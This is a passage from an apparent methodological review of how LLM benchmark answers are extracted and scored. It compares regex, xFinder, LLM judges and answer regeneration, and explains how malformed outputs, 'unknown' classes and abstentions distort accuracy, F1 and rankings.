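When the prompt set an answer format or included worked examples, the regular expressions did nearly as well as xFinder. Both methods did worst when the model reasoned before answering, even though that prompt also set a format. People found those responses only slightly harder to read than the others.

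The choice of extractor can reverse a conclusion about prompting. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, Mistral 7B's score with regular expressions was 55.2% when it was given only the question and 53.0% when it reasoned first. With xFinder, the scores were 57.1% and 58.0%. Reasoning thus seems to hurt Mistral when regular expressions extract the answers and to help it slightly when xFinder does. The xFinder result is more credible because xFinder agreed better with the human readers, but a gain of 0.9 points is small compared with the errors xFinder makes on long responses.

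In most disagreements between xFinder and the human readers, xFinder returned a letter and the readers saw no valid answer. Some of these cases depend on a debatable convention about whether an answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning is valid. In one response, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues told their readers to treat such contradictions as invalid. They also made 1,000 contradictory responses by changing only the final answer, and the larger xFinder model marked 1.9% of them as invalid. But many evaluators would accept the stated answer as the model's prediction, so extracting B here is reasonable.

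A more serious problem is that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it texts that listed the options and stated that one was correct without identifying it. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model returned a letter for 58.9% of the texts that used one such wording. Of those letters, 68.2% were correct, whereas random guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Since the texts contained no answer, xFinder must have used its own knowledge. When this happens, the tested model gets credit for the extractor's correct answers. These texts were deliberate traps, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary responses.

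### Language models as judges

A general language model can also read the response and decide whether it is correct. For their standard scores, Berriche and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the question, the correct answer and the response. They instructed it to copy out the answer in the response, without correcting or completing it, before judging whether that answer was right.

Using a judge can help when a response mentions the correct answer only in passing. In one example, Llama-3.3 had to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. It named the right type near the start, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded no answer. With an extractor that takes the first weakness code in a response, this one would have counted as correct.

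Human reviewers agreed with the judge, GPT-5.4, on all 80 randomly chosen responses. They also checked 120 harder cases, where the judge had found no answer or its result differed from that of regular expressions, and considered it right on 113. Its seven mistakes included missed answers and wrongly credited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded most of the same outputs separately. Its verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 99.6% of the time, and using them changed no model's overall accuracy by more than 0.22 points.

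One remaining weakness is that the judge is given the correct answer before it extracts the model's answer, which could make it more likely to find the correct answer in an ambiguous response. Agreement between two judges does not rule this out, because both could have the same bias. It would be safer to extract the model's answer before giving the judge the correct one.

Using a model as large as GPT-5.4 for every response is expensive. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller judge, BERT-as-a-Judge, which has 210 million parameters and takes about 200 milliseconds per response on a laptop processor. They trained it on about a million responses that a larger model had labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of test responses on which each method agreed with that larger model. In the middle column, the small judge handled only the responses that the regular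 expressions could not parse.

| Task | Regular expressions | Judge only after parse failures | Judge for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Using the judge only after parse failures improved results slightly. Most of the gain on multiple-choice and passage questions came from responses that the regular expressions had apparently parsed correctly. A team that checks only its parse failures would miss these errors.

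The comparison somewhat favours BERT-as-a-Judge, because the same larger model labelled both its training data and the test responses. The judge could have learned that model's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. This is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the larger model closely matched human graders. The judge did better even on mathematics, where the regular-expression method used Math-Verify, a Hugging Face tool that checks mathematical answers.

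Smaller general-purpose models are not a safe substitute. Without extra training, Qwen-3 0.6B judged only 50.2% of MMLU responses correctly, compared with 98.6% for the 14-billion-parameter version. BERT-as-a-Judge is also limited because it returns only "correct" or "incorrect". That is enough to compute accuracy, but macro-F1 also requires the label that the evaluated model chose.

### Asking the model to state its answer again

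The outputs of reasoning models are especially hard to parse because they often discuss several options before giving a final answer. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five extraction rules on five such models. Four of the rules can be applied to the same stored outputs, but the fifth also adds a format instruction to the prompt, so it needs new outputs.

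In one example, Qwen3-32B gave the text of an option instead of its letter and surrounded it with mathematical formatting. A search for phrases such as "the answer is" found nothing, and a broader version took a letter from the middle of the reasoning. Another rule returned the option's text, which did not match the expected letter. A search for the last capital letter returned C, which was a unit of measurement in the option. Only a search for a letter in brackets found the right answer.

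Scores varied just as much. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 15.3% to 72.1% depending on the extraction rule. Part of this range is unsurprising, since the team had designed several of the rules for the original MMLU. The highest-scoring rule was made for MMLU-Pro and came from a widely used evaluation toolkit.

The study's own method, Answer Regeneration, replaces extraction rules with a second prompt, which contains the original question, the model's full response and "Answer:". It then takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next word. On MMLU, every model scored higher with this method than with any extraction rule.

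| Model | Best extraction rule | Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Jo and colleagues point out that the three Qwen3 models now rank in order of size. This is weak evidence for the method, because the larger models may not be better at these questions. Their human check of 300 responses on which Answer Regeneration and the extraction rule disagreed is more useful. Answer Regeneration matched the human reading far more often. However, the reported results leave out responses with no definite answer or with several answers, where Answer Regeneration is most likely to supply an answer that the original response did not contain.

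Answer Regeneration runs a model again, so it can add something new rather than only re-score the original response. For example, 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's responses never finished their reasoning, but Answer Regeneration still produces an answer for each, much as a user might get one by telling the model to stop and choose.

The study also tested what happens when a different model produces the final answer from a response. Responses from Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% when Qwen3-32B produced the final answer and 86.9% when a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters did, so nearly all the necessary information was already in the responses. But responses from R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B produced the final answer and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B may have extracted the answers more accurately or corrected some of them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both the response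 and the final answer, which at least ensures that any correction is its own.

### A parser change that does not explain its result

In some studies, a large change in the score seems to come from the parser, but something else must also have changed. Dwivedi and Soni asked models to sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. Their original parser often failed on Llama 3.3 70B, so they replaced it. With five examples, parse failures fell from 76% to 2% and macro-F1 rose from 0.256 to 0.785.

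Their explanation is that the model wrote long responses that the original parser could not read. Their example is the response about diplomatic relations, in which a colon and asterisks come before the label "World". But the original parser, as printed, searches for each label anywhere in the text and ignores capitalization, so it would find "World" despite the punctuation.

The quoted response also looks too long for the experiment, which limited outputs to 20 tokens. The label comes after 19 words and several punctuation marks, so the model would have reached the limit before writing it, and neither parser could have found it.

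A larger problem is that, in the printed code, the original parser finds World, Sports or Business whenever the new parser does. The new parser can therefore recover an answer the original missed only if the output contains a variant of the fourth label, such as "Science & Technology" instead of "Science/Technology".

With no examples in the prompt, this could be the whole explanation, because the original parser failed on 39 outputs and 51 of the 200 articles were about science and technology. With five examples, however, the new parser read 148 outputs that the original could not. If all 148 named Science/Technology, at least 97 of them were wrong. Even if the other 51 were right, along with all 48 outputs that the original parser could read, macro-F1 could not exceed about 0.50. The printed parsers therefore cannot have produced both 0.256 and 0.785 from the same outputs.

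Either the code that produced the scores differs from the printed code, or the outputs changed between the two measurements. The outputs could plausibly have changed because a request limit spread data collection for this model over several days. Failed requests could have been counted as parse failures at first and received proper responses later. Only the stored outputs could show which explanation is correct.

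The new parser may also have introduced errors. Macro-F1 under this parser fell from 0.907 with no examples to 0.635 with two, while the parse-failure rate stayed at 0%. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the examples made the model worse at classifying articles. But a 0% failure rate means only that the parser found some label in every output, so part of the drop could come from the parser picking the wrong label.

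When an output is not a bare label, the new parser takes the first label it finds, ignoring case. It would return World for "This article about the World Cup belongs in Sports", and also for a response that mentions "the world's largest software company" before choosing Business. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples in the prompt led the model to write longer responses with more irrelevant context, and taking the first label does the most harm in such responses. The 20-token limit could add to the problem by cutting off a response after an early mention of "world" but before the actual answer.

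Some of the drop from 0.907 to 0.635 could therefore come from the parser. Dwivedi and Soni could estimate how much by reading a random sample of the two-example outputs and comparing the label the model chose with the one the parser returned. The sample should include outputs the parser scored as correct, because any wrongly credited answers would be among them.

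## Accuracy when some outputs cannot be read

Model B, from the earlier example with 100 items, gave 63 correct answers, 7 incorrect answers and 30 malformed outputs. Its accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats those 30. Let c be the number of correct predictions (63 for model B), v the number of outputs with a readable prediction (70), n the number of items (100) and K the number of options per question (2).

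Valid-only accuracy leaves out the malformed outputs, while all-items accuracy keeps every item and gives malformed outputs no credit:

valid-only accuracy = c / v

all-items accuracy = c / n

The parse rate, v/n, connects the two:

c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

A reader who knows valid-only accuracy and the parse rate can therefore work out all-items accuracy.

Some evaluators instead assign each malformed output a fallback label. A label drawn at random from K options is right with probability 1/K, so the expected score is:

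expected accuracy with a random fallback = (c + (n − v)/K) / n

If every malformed output is assigned a fixed fallback label, such as "negative", it is scored as correct whenever that label matches the true one. Of model B's 30 malformed outputs, 20 were on positive items and 10 on negative ones, so a "negative" fallback would make 10 of them correct.

| Rule for malformed outputs | Model A | Model B |
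|---|---|---|
| Drop them (valid-only) | 80% | 90% |
| Count them as wrong (all-items) | 80% | 63% |
| Assign a random label (expected score) | 80% | 78% |
| Always assign "positive" | 80% | 83% |
| Always assign "negative" | 80% | 73% |

Model B scores higher under two of these rules and lower under the other three. None of the rules uses the text of the 30 outputs. F1 also depends on which classes the malformed items belong to, so the same rule can affect F1 and accuracy differently.

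### Credit for an empty response

Well-known benchmarks assign a random answer when they cannot read one from the response. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of options per question from four to ten, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%. Its evaluation searches each response with one pattern, then with a backup, and picks an option at random if both fail.

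VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that read images, uses a similar rule to score CMMMU, a Chinese counterpart of the image benchmark MMMU. The code looks for option letters, then for the text of the options, and returns a random option if it finds neither. A disabled line next to the random choice would have returned an empty answer instead. An empty response gets a random option because the searches for option text require at least one word.

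A model that returned nothing would therefore have an expected score of 25% on four-option questions and 10% on ten-option questions. Its all-items accuracy would be 0%, and its valid-only accuracy would be undefined because v would be zero.

There is a reasonable argument for random fallback. Under all-items scoring, a model that guesses when it is unsure gets some credit, while one that gives no readable answer gets none. Random fallback removes this advantage. It also gives every item exactly one prediction, so accuracy still equals micro-F1. But the extra credit comes from the scoring code, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of:

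√((n − v) × (1/K) × (1 − 1/K)) / n

For model B this is 2.7 percentage points. If the evaluator scored the same 100 outputs many times, model B would beat model A about 18% of the time by chance alone. Giving each malformed output 1/K of a point would avoid this noise. Fixing the random seed would make the score repeatable, but the score would still depend on which seed was chosen.

Even a little random credit can matter when models score close together. On 1 September 2026, the top three models in *MMLU Pro* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, scored 92.38%, 91.59% and 91.50%. With ten options, a model whose output is malformed 1% of the time gains an expected 0.1 points from random fallback, about the same as the 0.09-point gap between second and third place.

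### Bounds on the missing answers

Another approach is to ask what model B would have scored if all its outputs had been readable. At worst, all 30 missing answers would have been wrong, and at best, all 30 would have been right:

lower bound = c / n

upper bound = (c + n − v) / n

For model B, the bounds are 63% and 93%. The distance between them is always the share of malformed outputs, here 30 points.

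Model A's 80% lies between model B's bounds, so either model could be more accurate. Model B would overtake model A if it would have been right on at least 18 of the 30 missing items. That is plausible, since it was right on 90% of the readable items in each class, but the missing items may have been harder. If both models have malformed outputs, the ranking is certain only when one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

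The bounds assume that the parser read the other 70 outputs correctly. If it sometimes took a stray letter as the answer, the true accuracy could lie outside the bounds.

When nearly every output is readable, the rule for scoring unreadable ones hardly affects accuracy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to models directly and through the companies' chatbots. They extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. Models scored 3.4 points higher on average when queried directly, a gap far too large for the other 0.1% of responses to explain.

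*SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to the same safety facts in different settings, had only two unparseable outputs out of 43,200. To bound their influence, it recalculated its results twice, assigning both outputs first to one outcome and then to the other. No effect moved by more than 0.167 points, and no conclusion changed.

### When dropping malformed outputs is harmless

Let r be the model's accuracy on the readable outputs, and m the accuracy it would have had on the rest. Its accuracy on all items would then be:

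full accuracy = (v/n) × r + (1 − v/n) × m

Valid-only accuracy is simply r, so its error is:

valid-only accuracy − full accuracy = (1 − v/n) × (r − m)

The error is zero if every output is readable or if r = m. Dropping malformed outputs is therefore harmless when readability is unrelated to correctness, for example when a server loses responses at random. If model B would have been right on half of its missing items, its full accuracy would be 78%, and valid-only accuracy would be 12 points too high.

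In practice, readability and correctness are often related, for example because harder questions tend to produce more malformed outputs. The relation can also differ between models, as Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, which tests what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read. They used six patterns to read the multiple-choice answers, then had another model judge the responses that matched none. Their counts before and after this second step show how many of the unread answers were right. The table gives the scores in percent, including the all-items scores and upper bounds calculated from those counts.

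| Model and language | Items scored at first | Valid-only | All-items | Upper bound | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 103 of 137 | 92.2 | 69.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kiswahili | 101 of 135 | 78.2 | 58.5 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | 97 of 137 | 53.6 | 38.0 | 67.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 132 of 137 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 27.0 |

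In English, all 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unread answers were right, so its final score equals the upper bound. Only 15 of Qwen3-1.7B's 40 unread answers were right. Dropping the unread answers made Claude look 2 points worse and Qwen almost 5 points better.

In all four rows, valid-only accuracy is closer to the final score than all-items accuracy. The final scores are not perfect, though, because the judge had to decide whether a response indicated the correct letter, and so had access to the right answer when reading ambiguous responses. The judge was also a Claude model, which might have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5.

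Another problem with valid-only scores is that each model's score covers a different set of questions. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping only the items on which all the compared outputs are readable. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) did this for a test of sorting 38,377 documents into sixteen categories. It compared three prompts for each model, first counting unparseable responses as errors and then excluding every document for which any of the three prompts produced one.

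Mistral 7B failed to give a parseable response on 2,771 documents, compared with nine for gpt-oss-20b. Leaving such documents out raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points with every prompt. No comparison between prompts reversed for any model, and none gained or lost statistical significance. The gap between two of Qwen's prompts changed the most, shrinking from 1.28 to 0.79 points. This is good evidence that malformed outputs did not cause the differences between prompts, at least on documents that all three prompts could handle.

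### Two readable outputs in 1,000

The cybersecurity audit contains a much more extreme case. In one CTI-Bench task, models read 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and must give the code for the underlying type of weakness in each. The parser found a code in only two of Gemma-4's outputs, and both codes were correct. Another 945 outputs contained text but no code, including one that repeated the same number over and over.

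Gemma-4 scores 100.0% under the released scoring rule, which drops malformed outputs, and this places it at the top of the ten models. Its all-items accuracy is 0.2%, which places it at the bottom. The bounds run from 0.2% to 100%, so they don't narrow the range between these two scores.

When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with their standard setup, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. A model with that accuracy would get two answers out of two right about half the time, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

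The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task for which valid-only and all-items accuracy differ by more than 5 points. The table shows six of them, in percent, next to the score from the standard setup.

| Model | Task | Valid-only | All-items | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | CTI-Bench, type of weakness | 100.0 | 0.2 | 70.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron | SECURE, questions on weaknesses | 100.0 | 9.4 | 94.1 |
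| Foundation-Sec | SECURE, true or false | 77.8 | 1.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 66.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4 | SECURE, questions on weaknesses | 42.9 | 0.6 | 92.3 |
| Primus-Merged | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 17.6 | 0.2 | 45.0 |

In all 19 cases, valid-only accuracy was closer to the standard score than all-items accuracy was. This suggests that most of the malformed outputs came from poor prompts, settings or parsers, and that the models could have answered many of the questions. The comparison is rough because the standard setup generated new responses and graded them differently.

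Valid-only accuracy was still unreliable. It was within 7 points of the standard score in 12 cases but more than 20 points away in the other seven, usually below it. Gemma-4's 42.9%, for example, comes from 6 correct answers among 14 readable outputs. With so few, neither rule gives a useful estimate, and the evaluator needs a better parser or new responses.

The same problem affects scores that give partial credit. In an AthenaBench task, models rate the severity of vulnerabilities on a scale that runs up to 10. If D is the average gap between the predicted and correct severity, the score is:

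score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D/7.7)

The released code leaves out predictions it cannot parse. Berriche and colleagues included them and assigned each the maximum gap of 10. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma-4's score fell the most, from 85.4% to 0.0%.

This penalty is harsher than giving no credit. A gap of 10 contributes 1 − 10/7.7, or about −0.3, to the average, while an answer with no credit would contribute 0. A model with perfect answers on half the items and malformed outputs on the other half would score 35% instead of 50%. If the correct severity is 7.5, a readable answer can miss by at most 7.5, so a malformed output scores lower than even the worst readable answer.

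Part of the fall in scores therefore comes from the size of the penalty. With the standard setup, Gemma-4 scored 87.8% on this task, close to its score when malformed outputs were left out.

### What recent papers do

Recent papers use different rules for scoring unreadable outputs, and some use more than one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* counts unparseable responses as errors in its main results, which it describes as the conservative choice. Its second test uses 2,909 documents that belong to none of the categories and that a model should reject. A label outside the list of categories counts as a rejection there, so a kind of response that is an error in the main results is scored as correct.

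*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, counts every missing answer as wrong, on the grounds that none is a correct answer. Missing answers include responses in which the model said it lacked necessary information, such as an image it could not interpret, and questions on which a content filter or server error prevented any response. The paper reports how often they occurred.

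That reasoning is weak for server errors, which are not evidence about the model's knowledge of statistics. For example, GPT-5.4's near-zero score on SecEval came entirely from rejected requests. Resending failed requests or leaving them out of the score would be better.

On their original mathematics questions, Kim and Jung counted responses that finished without a valid option as wrong and left out responses that never finished, so only the first kind lowers a model's accuracy. When they removed the correct option from each question, they left out both kinds. Their accuracy and abstention rates therefore cover different sets of responses, which makes them harder to compare.

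*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, which asks models how much responsibility or blame people in a story deserve, drops invalid predictions from its accuracy figures. It also measures whether models rank the people in a story in the same order as human judges, but one invalid prediction removes the whole story from this measure. If each prediction has an independent 95% chance of being valid, a story with three people has an 86% chance of being included.

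Lelièvre and colleagues exclude multiple-choice answers that the second model cannot resolve, rather than counting them as wrong, and report the number excluded next to the accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* gives instruction-following its own column. Phi-4-mini scored higher than Qwen3-1.7B for following instructions (95.0% vs. 86.5%) but lower for accuracy (54.6% vs. 70.2%), a difference that a single combined score would hide.

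*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports how often outputs were invalid and advises caution about results where that rate is unusually high. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B on the World Values Survey when asked for a probability for each possible answer. About 85% of its outputs were invalid. Of the 440 valid outputs, 18.2% correctly predicted the person's answer, so less than 3% of all outputs were both valid and correct. The paper rightly calls these results effectively unusable.

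Reporting both valid-only and all-items accuracy is safest, but it also helps to check whether a better parser would make them agree. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), another test of simulated survey answers, added rules for matching responses to the permitted options. For example, its parser accepts a full sentence that names exactly one option, but rejects "Agree" if the options include both "Agree a little" and "Agree strongly". The added rules recovered 2,179 previously invalid answers, 2,119 of them from Mistral. Without these rules, the choice between valid-only and all-items scoring would have affected Mistral far more than the other eight models.

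### Is a format failure a failure of ability?

The main argument for counting malformed outputs as wrong is that they provide no usable answer, even if the model could have given the correct one. A program that needs a label cannot use a response without one, and a person who asks a question and gets a stream of repeated numbers has not received an answer.

Valid-only scoring also creates a bad incentive. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the model scored 80% when its malformed outputs were dropped, but 60% when it had to answer everything. A developer who used valid-only accuracy to choose between versions of a model could favour the one that fails to answer hard questions.

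The argument for separating format from ability is that most benchmarks are presented as tests of something other than format. Yue (2024) describes *MMMU* as a test of college-level subject knowledge and deliberate reasoning, neither of which is needed to put a letter after the word "Answer". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* acknowledges that its rule mixes classification accuracy with the ability to follow instructions.

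Lelièvre and colleagues tried to design questions that would separate a model's knowledge from its ability to follow instructions. They wrote even the Kiswahili test in English, because a model that failed on questions written in Kiswahili might have misunderstood the instructions. Counting an oddly formatted answer as wrong would bring back some of this confusion.

These arguments are strongest for different kinds of output. A test of knowledge should give credit for a response that names the right option but leaves out the required tags, but not for one that contains no answer. The standard setup used by Berriche and colleagues handles both cases sensibly, because its judge accepts an answer in any format and counts responses without one as wrong. They call their choice of denominator defensible but not the only possible one.

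This rule is probably the best default for a benchmark of knowledge, because it does not penalise harmless formatting or reward a model for giving no answer. It works only if the prompt and settings give the model a fair chance to answer. Gemma-4's outputs on the weakness task contained almost no answers, but it got most of the questions right when Berriche and colleagues reran it with the standard setup. A low parse rate is a reason to read some of the outputs and fix the setup before counting anything as wrong.

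The strict rule is more appropriate for a company choosing a model for its software. The company should test each model with the prompt and parser it plans to use, and count a response as a failure if the parser cannot read it. If the software will retry after a malformed output, the test should allow the same number of retries.

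## F1 when some outputs cannot be read

When every item stays in the test, a malformed output lowers accuracy exactly as much as a wrong answer does. It lowers F1 less, because a wrong answer reduces the scores of two classes and a malformed output reduces only one.

Opitz writes the F1 of a class in a form that makes this easy to see:

F1 = 2 × correct / (predicted + actual)

"Correct" is the number of items the model correctly assigns to the class, "predicted" is the total number it assigns there, and "actual" is the number that belong there. A wrong label raises the "predicted" count of the class the model chose, which lowers that class's F1. A malformed output doesn't raise the "predicted" count of any class, so it lowers F1 only for the item's true class.

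The table shows the effect of applying five rules to model B's 30 malformed outputs, 20 of them on positive items and 10 on negative ones. The counts are for the positive class.

| Rule for malformed outputs | TP | FP | FN | Positive-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 27 | 4 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Keep them without credit | 27 | 4 | 23 | 0.667 | 0.738 |
| Always assign "negative" | 27 | 4 | 23 | 0.667 | 0.720 |
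| Always assign "positive" | 47 | 14 | 3 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Always assign the wrong label | 27 | 14 | 23 | 0.593 | 0.627 |

Model A, which has no malformed outputs, scores 0.80 on both measures. Model B scores higher under two of the rules. Counting malformed outputs but giving them no credit produces the same positive-class F1 as labeling them "negative", because the F1 formula ignores true negatives. Accuracy differs by 10 points between those two rules.

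This leniency can favour the model with more malformed outputs. Model A correctly labels 40 of the 50 negative items, and model B only 36. But when malformed outputs are kept in the scoring but get no credit, model B's F1 for the negative class is 0.809, slightly above model A's 0.80. This is because model B gave no label to 20 positive items, so it had fewer chances to mislabel a positive item as negative.

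Dwivedi and Soni's stated rule, which counts a parse failure against every class, would be much harsher. They call it equivalent to a random incorrect prediction, but such a prediction adds only one false positive and one false negative in total. Under their rule, model B's positive-class F1 would be 0.446, compared with 0.593 if all 30 malformed outputs were wrong labels.

Their published scores don't follow the rule either. With five examples in the prompt, the original parser failed on 152 of 200 outputs. Under the rule, every class would have at least 152 false positives and 152 false negatives, so macro-F1 could not exceed about 0.07, but they report 0.256. The paper probably misstates the rule, and the code probably calculated F1 in a more ordinary way.

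### Dropping failures from F1

Zhou and Li leave malformed outputs out of F1 and out of their safety measures. This makes little difference to their main results. Llama 3.1 8B, which had a macro-F1 of 0.464 in its best setting, gave malformed outputs for three of the 300 patient messages. Its recall figures are only possible if it gave a valid label to all 63 urgent and emergency messages, so the three malformed outputs were for less urgent messages. Counting them as missed would lower its macro-F1 by about 0.003 at most.

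The same rule could hide a serious problem if the failures fell on emergencies. The highest failure rate in the study, 2.7%, is eight messages, and the test has only 26 emergencies. A model might recognise 13 emergencies, mislabel five and give malformed output on the other eight. Its emergency recall would be 72% with the failures dropped, although it recognised only half the emergencies. Zhou and Li handle failures more cautiously in a simulation where two models share the work with a human reviewer, who receives any message with an invalid output.

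Dropping unreadable outputs can also raise measured accuracy on one class and lower it on another, as happened in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). A strict parser rejected 58.3% of one model's outputs, while a more lenient one rejected only 1.9%. Switching from the strict parser to the lenient one lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 71.5% on claims that were true both before and after the test altered their wording, and raised it on claims whose correct label was false. These opposite errors matter more for F1 than for overall accuracy because F1 is calculated from the results for each class.

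### A class called "unknown"

Scoring code often stores a malformed output as a label such as "unknown" and passes it to the F1 function along with the real labels. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in either the correct answers or the predictions. "Unknown" is never a correct answer, so its F1 is zero. If there are K real classes, the average now covers K + 1:

macro-F1 with the invalid class = K/(K + 1) × macro-F1 over the real classes

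Model B's macro-F1 falls by a third, from 0.738 to 0.492, when "unknown" is counted as a class. A single malformed output would be enough to cause a reduction of that size. Suppose a model takes a test with 500 items in each of two classes, gets 999 right and garbles one. Its macro-F1 is 0.9995 over the two real classes and 0.67 with "unknown" included. The reduction is a fifth with four classes and about 1% with 100.

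The error would have changed the conclusions of the triage study by putting Llama 3.1 8B slightly behind BioBERT instead of clearly ahead. Llama's macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.464 to about 0.37 because of three messages out of 300. BioBERT, the best of the classifiers that Zhou and Li trained for the task, always gave a valid label and scored 0.378.

Dwivedi and Soni's parser returns "Unknown" when it fails, and they could easily have made the mistake of counting "Unknown" as a fifth class when averaging F1. It seems they did not, because they report an F1 of 0.796 with no examples in the prompt. The original parser failed on 39 of 200 outputs in that setting, so a five-class average could have been at most 0.72.

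The problem gets worse if the parser passes on labels the model invented. Volkanovska (2025), in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, had four models label climate and biodiversity terms in scientific texts. Some invalid labels were misspellings, such as "climate-impats", and others mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters. Invalid labels were rare, and most came from the smaller models. On the biodiversity texts, which have six real categories, those models still invented more than 15 others. Averaging over 21 classes instead of six would multiply macro-F1 by 0.29.

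Fixing the list of classes before scoring, which scikit-learn allows through its "labels" parameter, keeps malformed outputs from being scored as an extra class. They still count as false negatives for their true classes. The extra class would be an odd penalty for bad formatting, since its effect on the score depends on the number of classes and hardly at all on the number of failures.

Invalid outputs can earn credit on tasks where "none" is a real class. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a benchmark on financial documents, includes a task in which models sort numbers into seven classes, one of which is "none". Any number the model omits is labelled "none", and an invalid output counts as making no predictions. If the code applies both rules as written, an invalid output results in every number being labelled "none", which is correct for some of them. "None" would then act as a fallback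 label and earn some credit, although the benchmark describes invalid outputs as scored as wrong.

### When F1 is undefined

If a class appears in neither the correct answers nor the predictions, it has no true positives, false positives or false negatives, so its F1 formula becomes 0/0. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 and shows a warning. Its `zero_division` setting can change the value to 1, or to "not a number", which leaves the class out of the average.

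Dropping malformed outputs can create this situation. Suppose a test has two common classes, on which a model's F1 is 0.9 and 0.8, and a rare class with five items. The model's output is malformed on all five, and it never uses the rare label elsewhere. With all items kept, the five false negatives give the rare class an F1 of 0, and macro-F1 is 0.57. If the evaluator drops the malformed outputs, the rare class has no counts left, and macro-F1 depends on the setting:

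| Value for the undefined class | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| Left out of the average | 0.85 |

The evaluator also gets 0.85 if they don't specify the classes, because the rare label no longer appears in the data passed to scikit-learn. Two of these scores don't reflect the model's complete failure on the rare class. Keeping every item avoids this problem, because the rare class then has false negatives and a defined F1.

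A model that never gives a readable answer has an F1 of 0, as long as the test has some positive items. Its precision is 0/0, but F1 can still be calculated from counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

### Micro-F1 and the incentive to guess

With c correct predictions, v readable outputs and n items, micro-F1 over the real labels is:

micro-F1 = 2c / (n + v)

Micro-F1 is the harmonic mean of valid-only accuracy (c/v) and all-items accuracy (c/n). Model B's micro-F1 is 126/170, or 0.741, which lies between its accuracies of 0.90 and 0.63. Adding "unknown" as a class makes the 30 malformed outputs count as predictions, which raises v to 100 and lowers micro-F1 to 0.63, the same as all-items accuracy.

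*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to score abstentions. Its benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which city or year something happened in. A second model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If v is the number of attempted questions, this is again 2c/(n + v).

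The score is meant to discourage guessing, but it does so only weakly. Suppose a model answers one more question instead of abstaining, and has a probability q of being right. The numerator rises by 2q on average and the denominator rises by 1 in any case, so the guess raises the expected score if:

(2c + 2q) / (n + v + 1) > 2c / (n + v)

Multiplying out and simplifying gives:

q > c / (n + v) = F/2

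Here F is the current F-score. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than F/2. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always helps, and credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem. The incentive to guess is stronger than their result implies, because F/2 is below 50% for any model that is less than perfect.

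Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had an F-score of 35.0% in their results, so any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. It answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 35.0%. If it had guessed on those and been right a fifth of the time, its F-score would have risen to 35.9%, but its share of wrong answers would have risen to 64.1%.

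In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to the prompt, intended to reduce false answers and encourage abstention. With Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, abstentions fell from 2.67% to 0.67%, correct answers rose from 6.67% to 7.33%, and wrong answers rose from 90.67% to 92.00%. Wrong answers made up about two thirds of the net increase in answers, but the F-score still rose from 6.76% to 7.35%.

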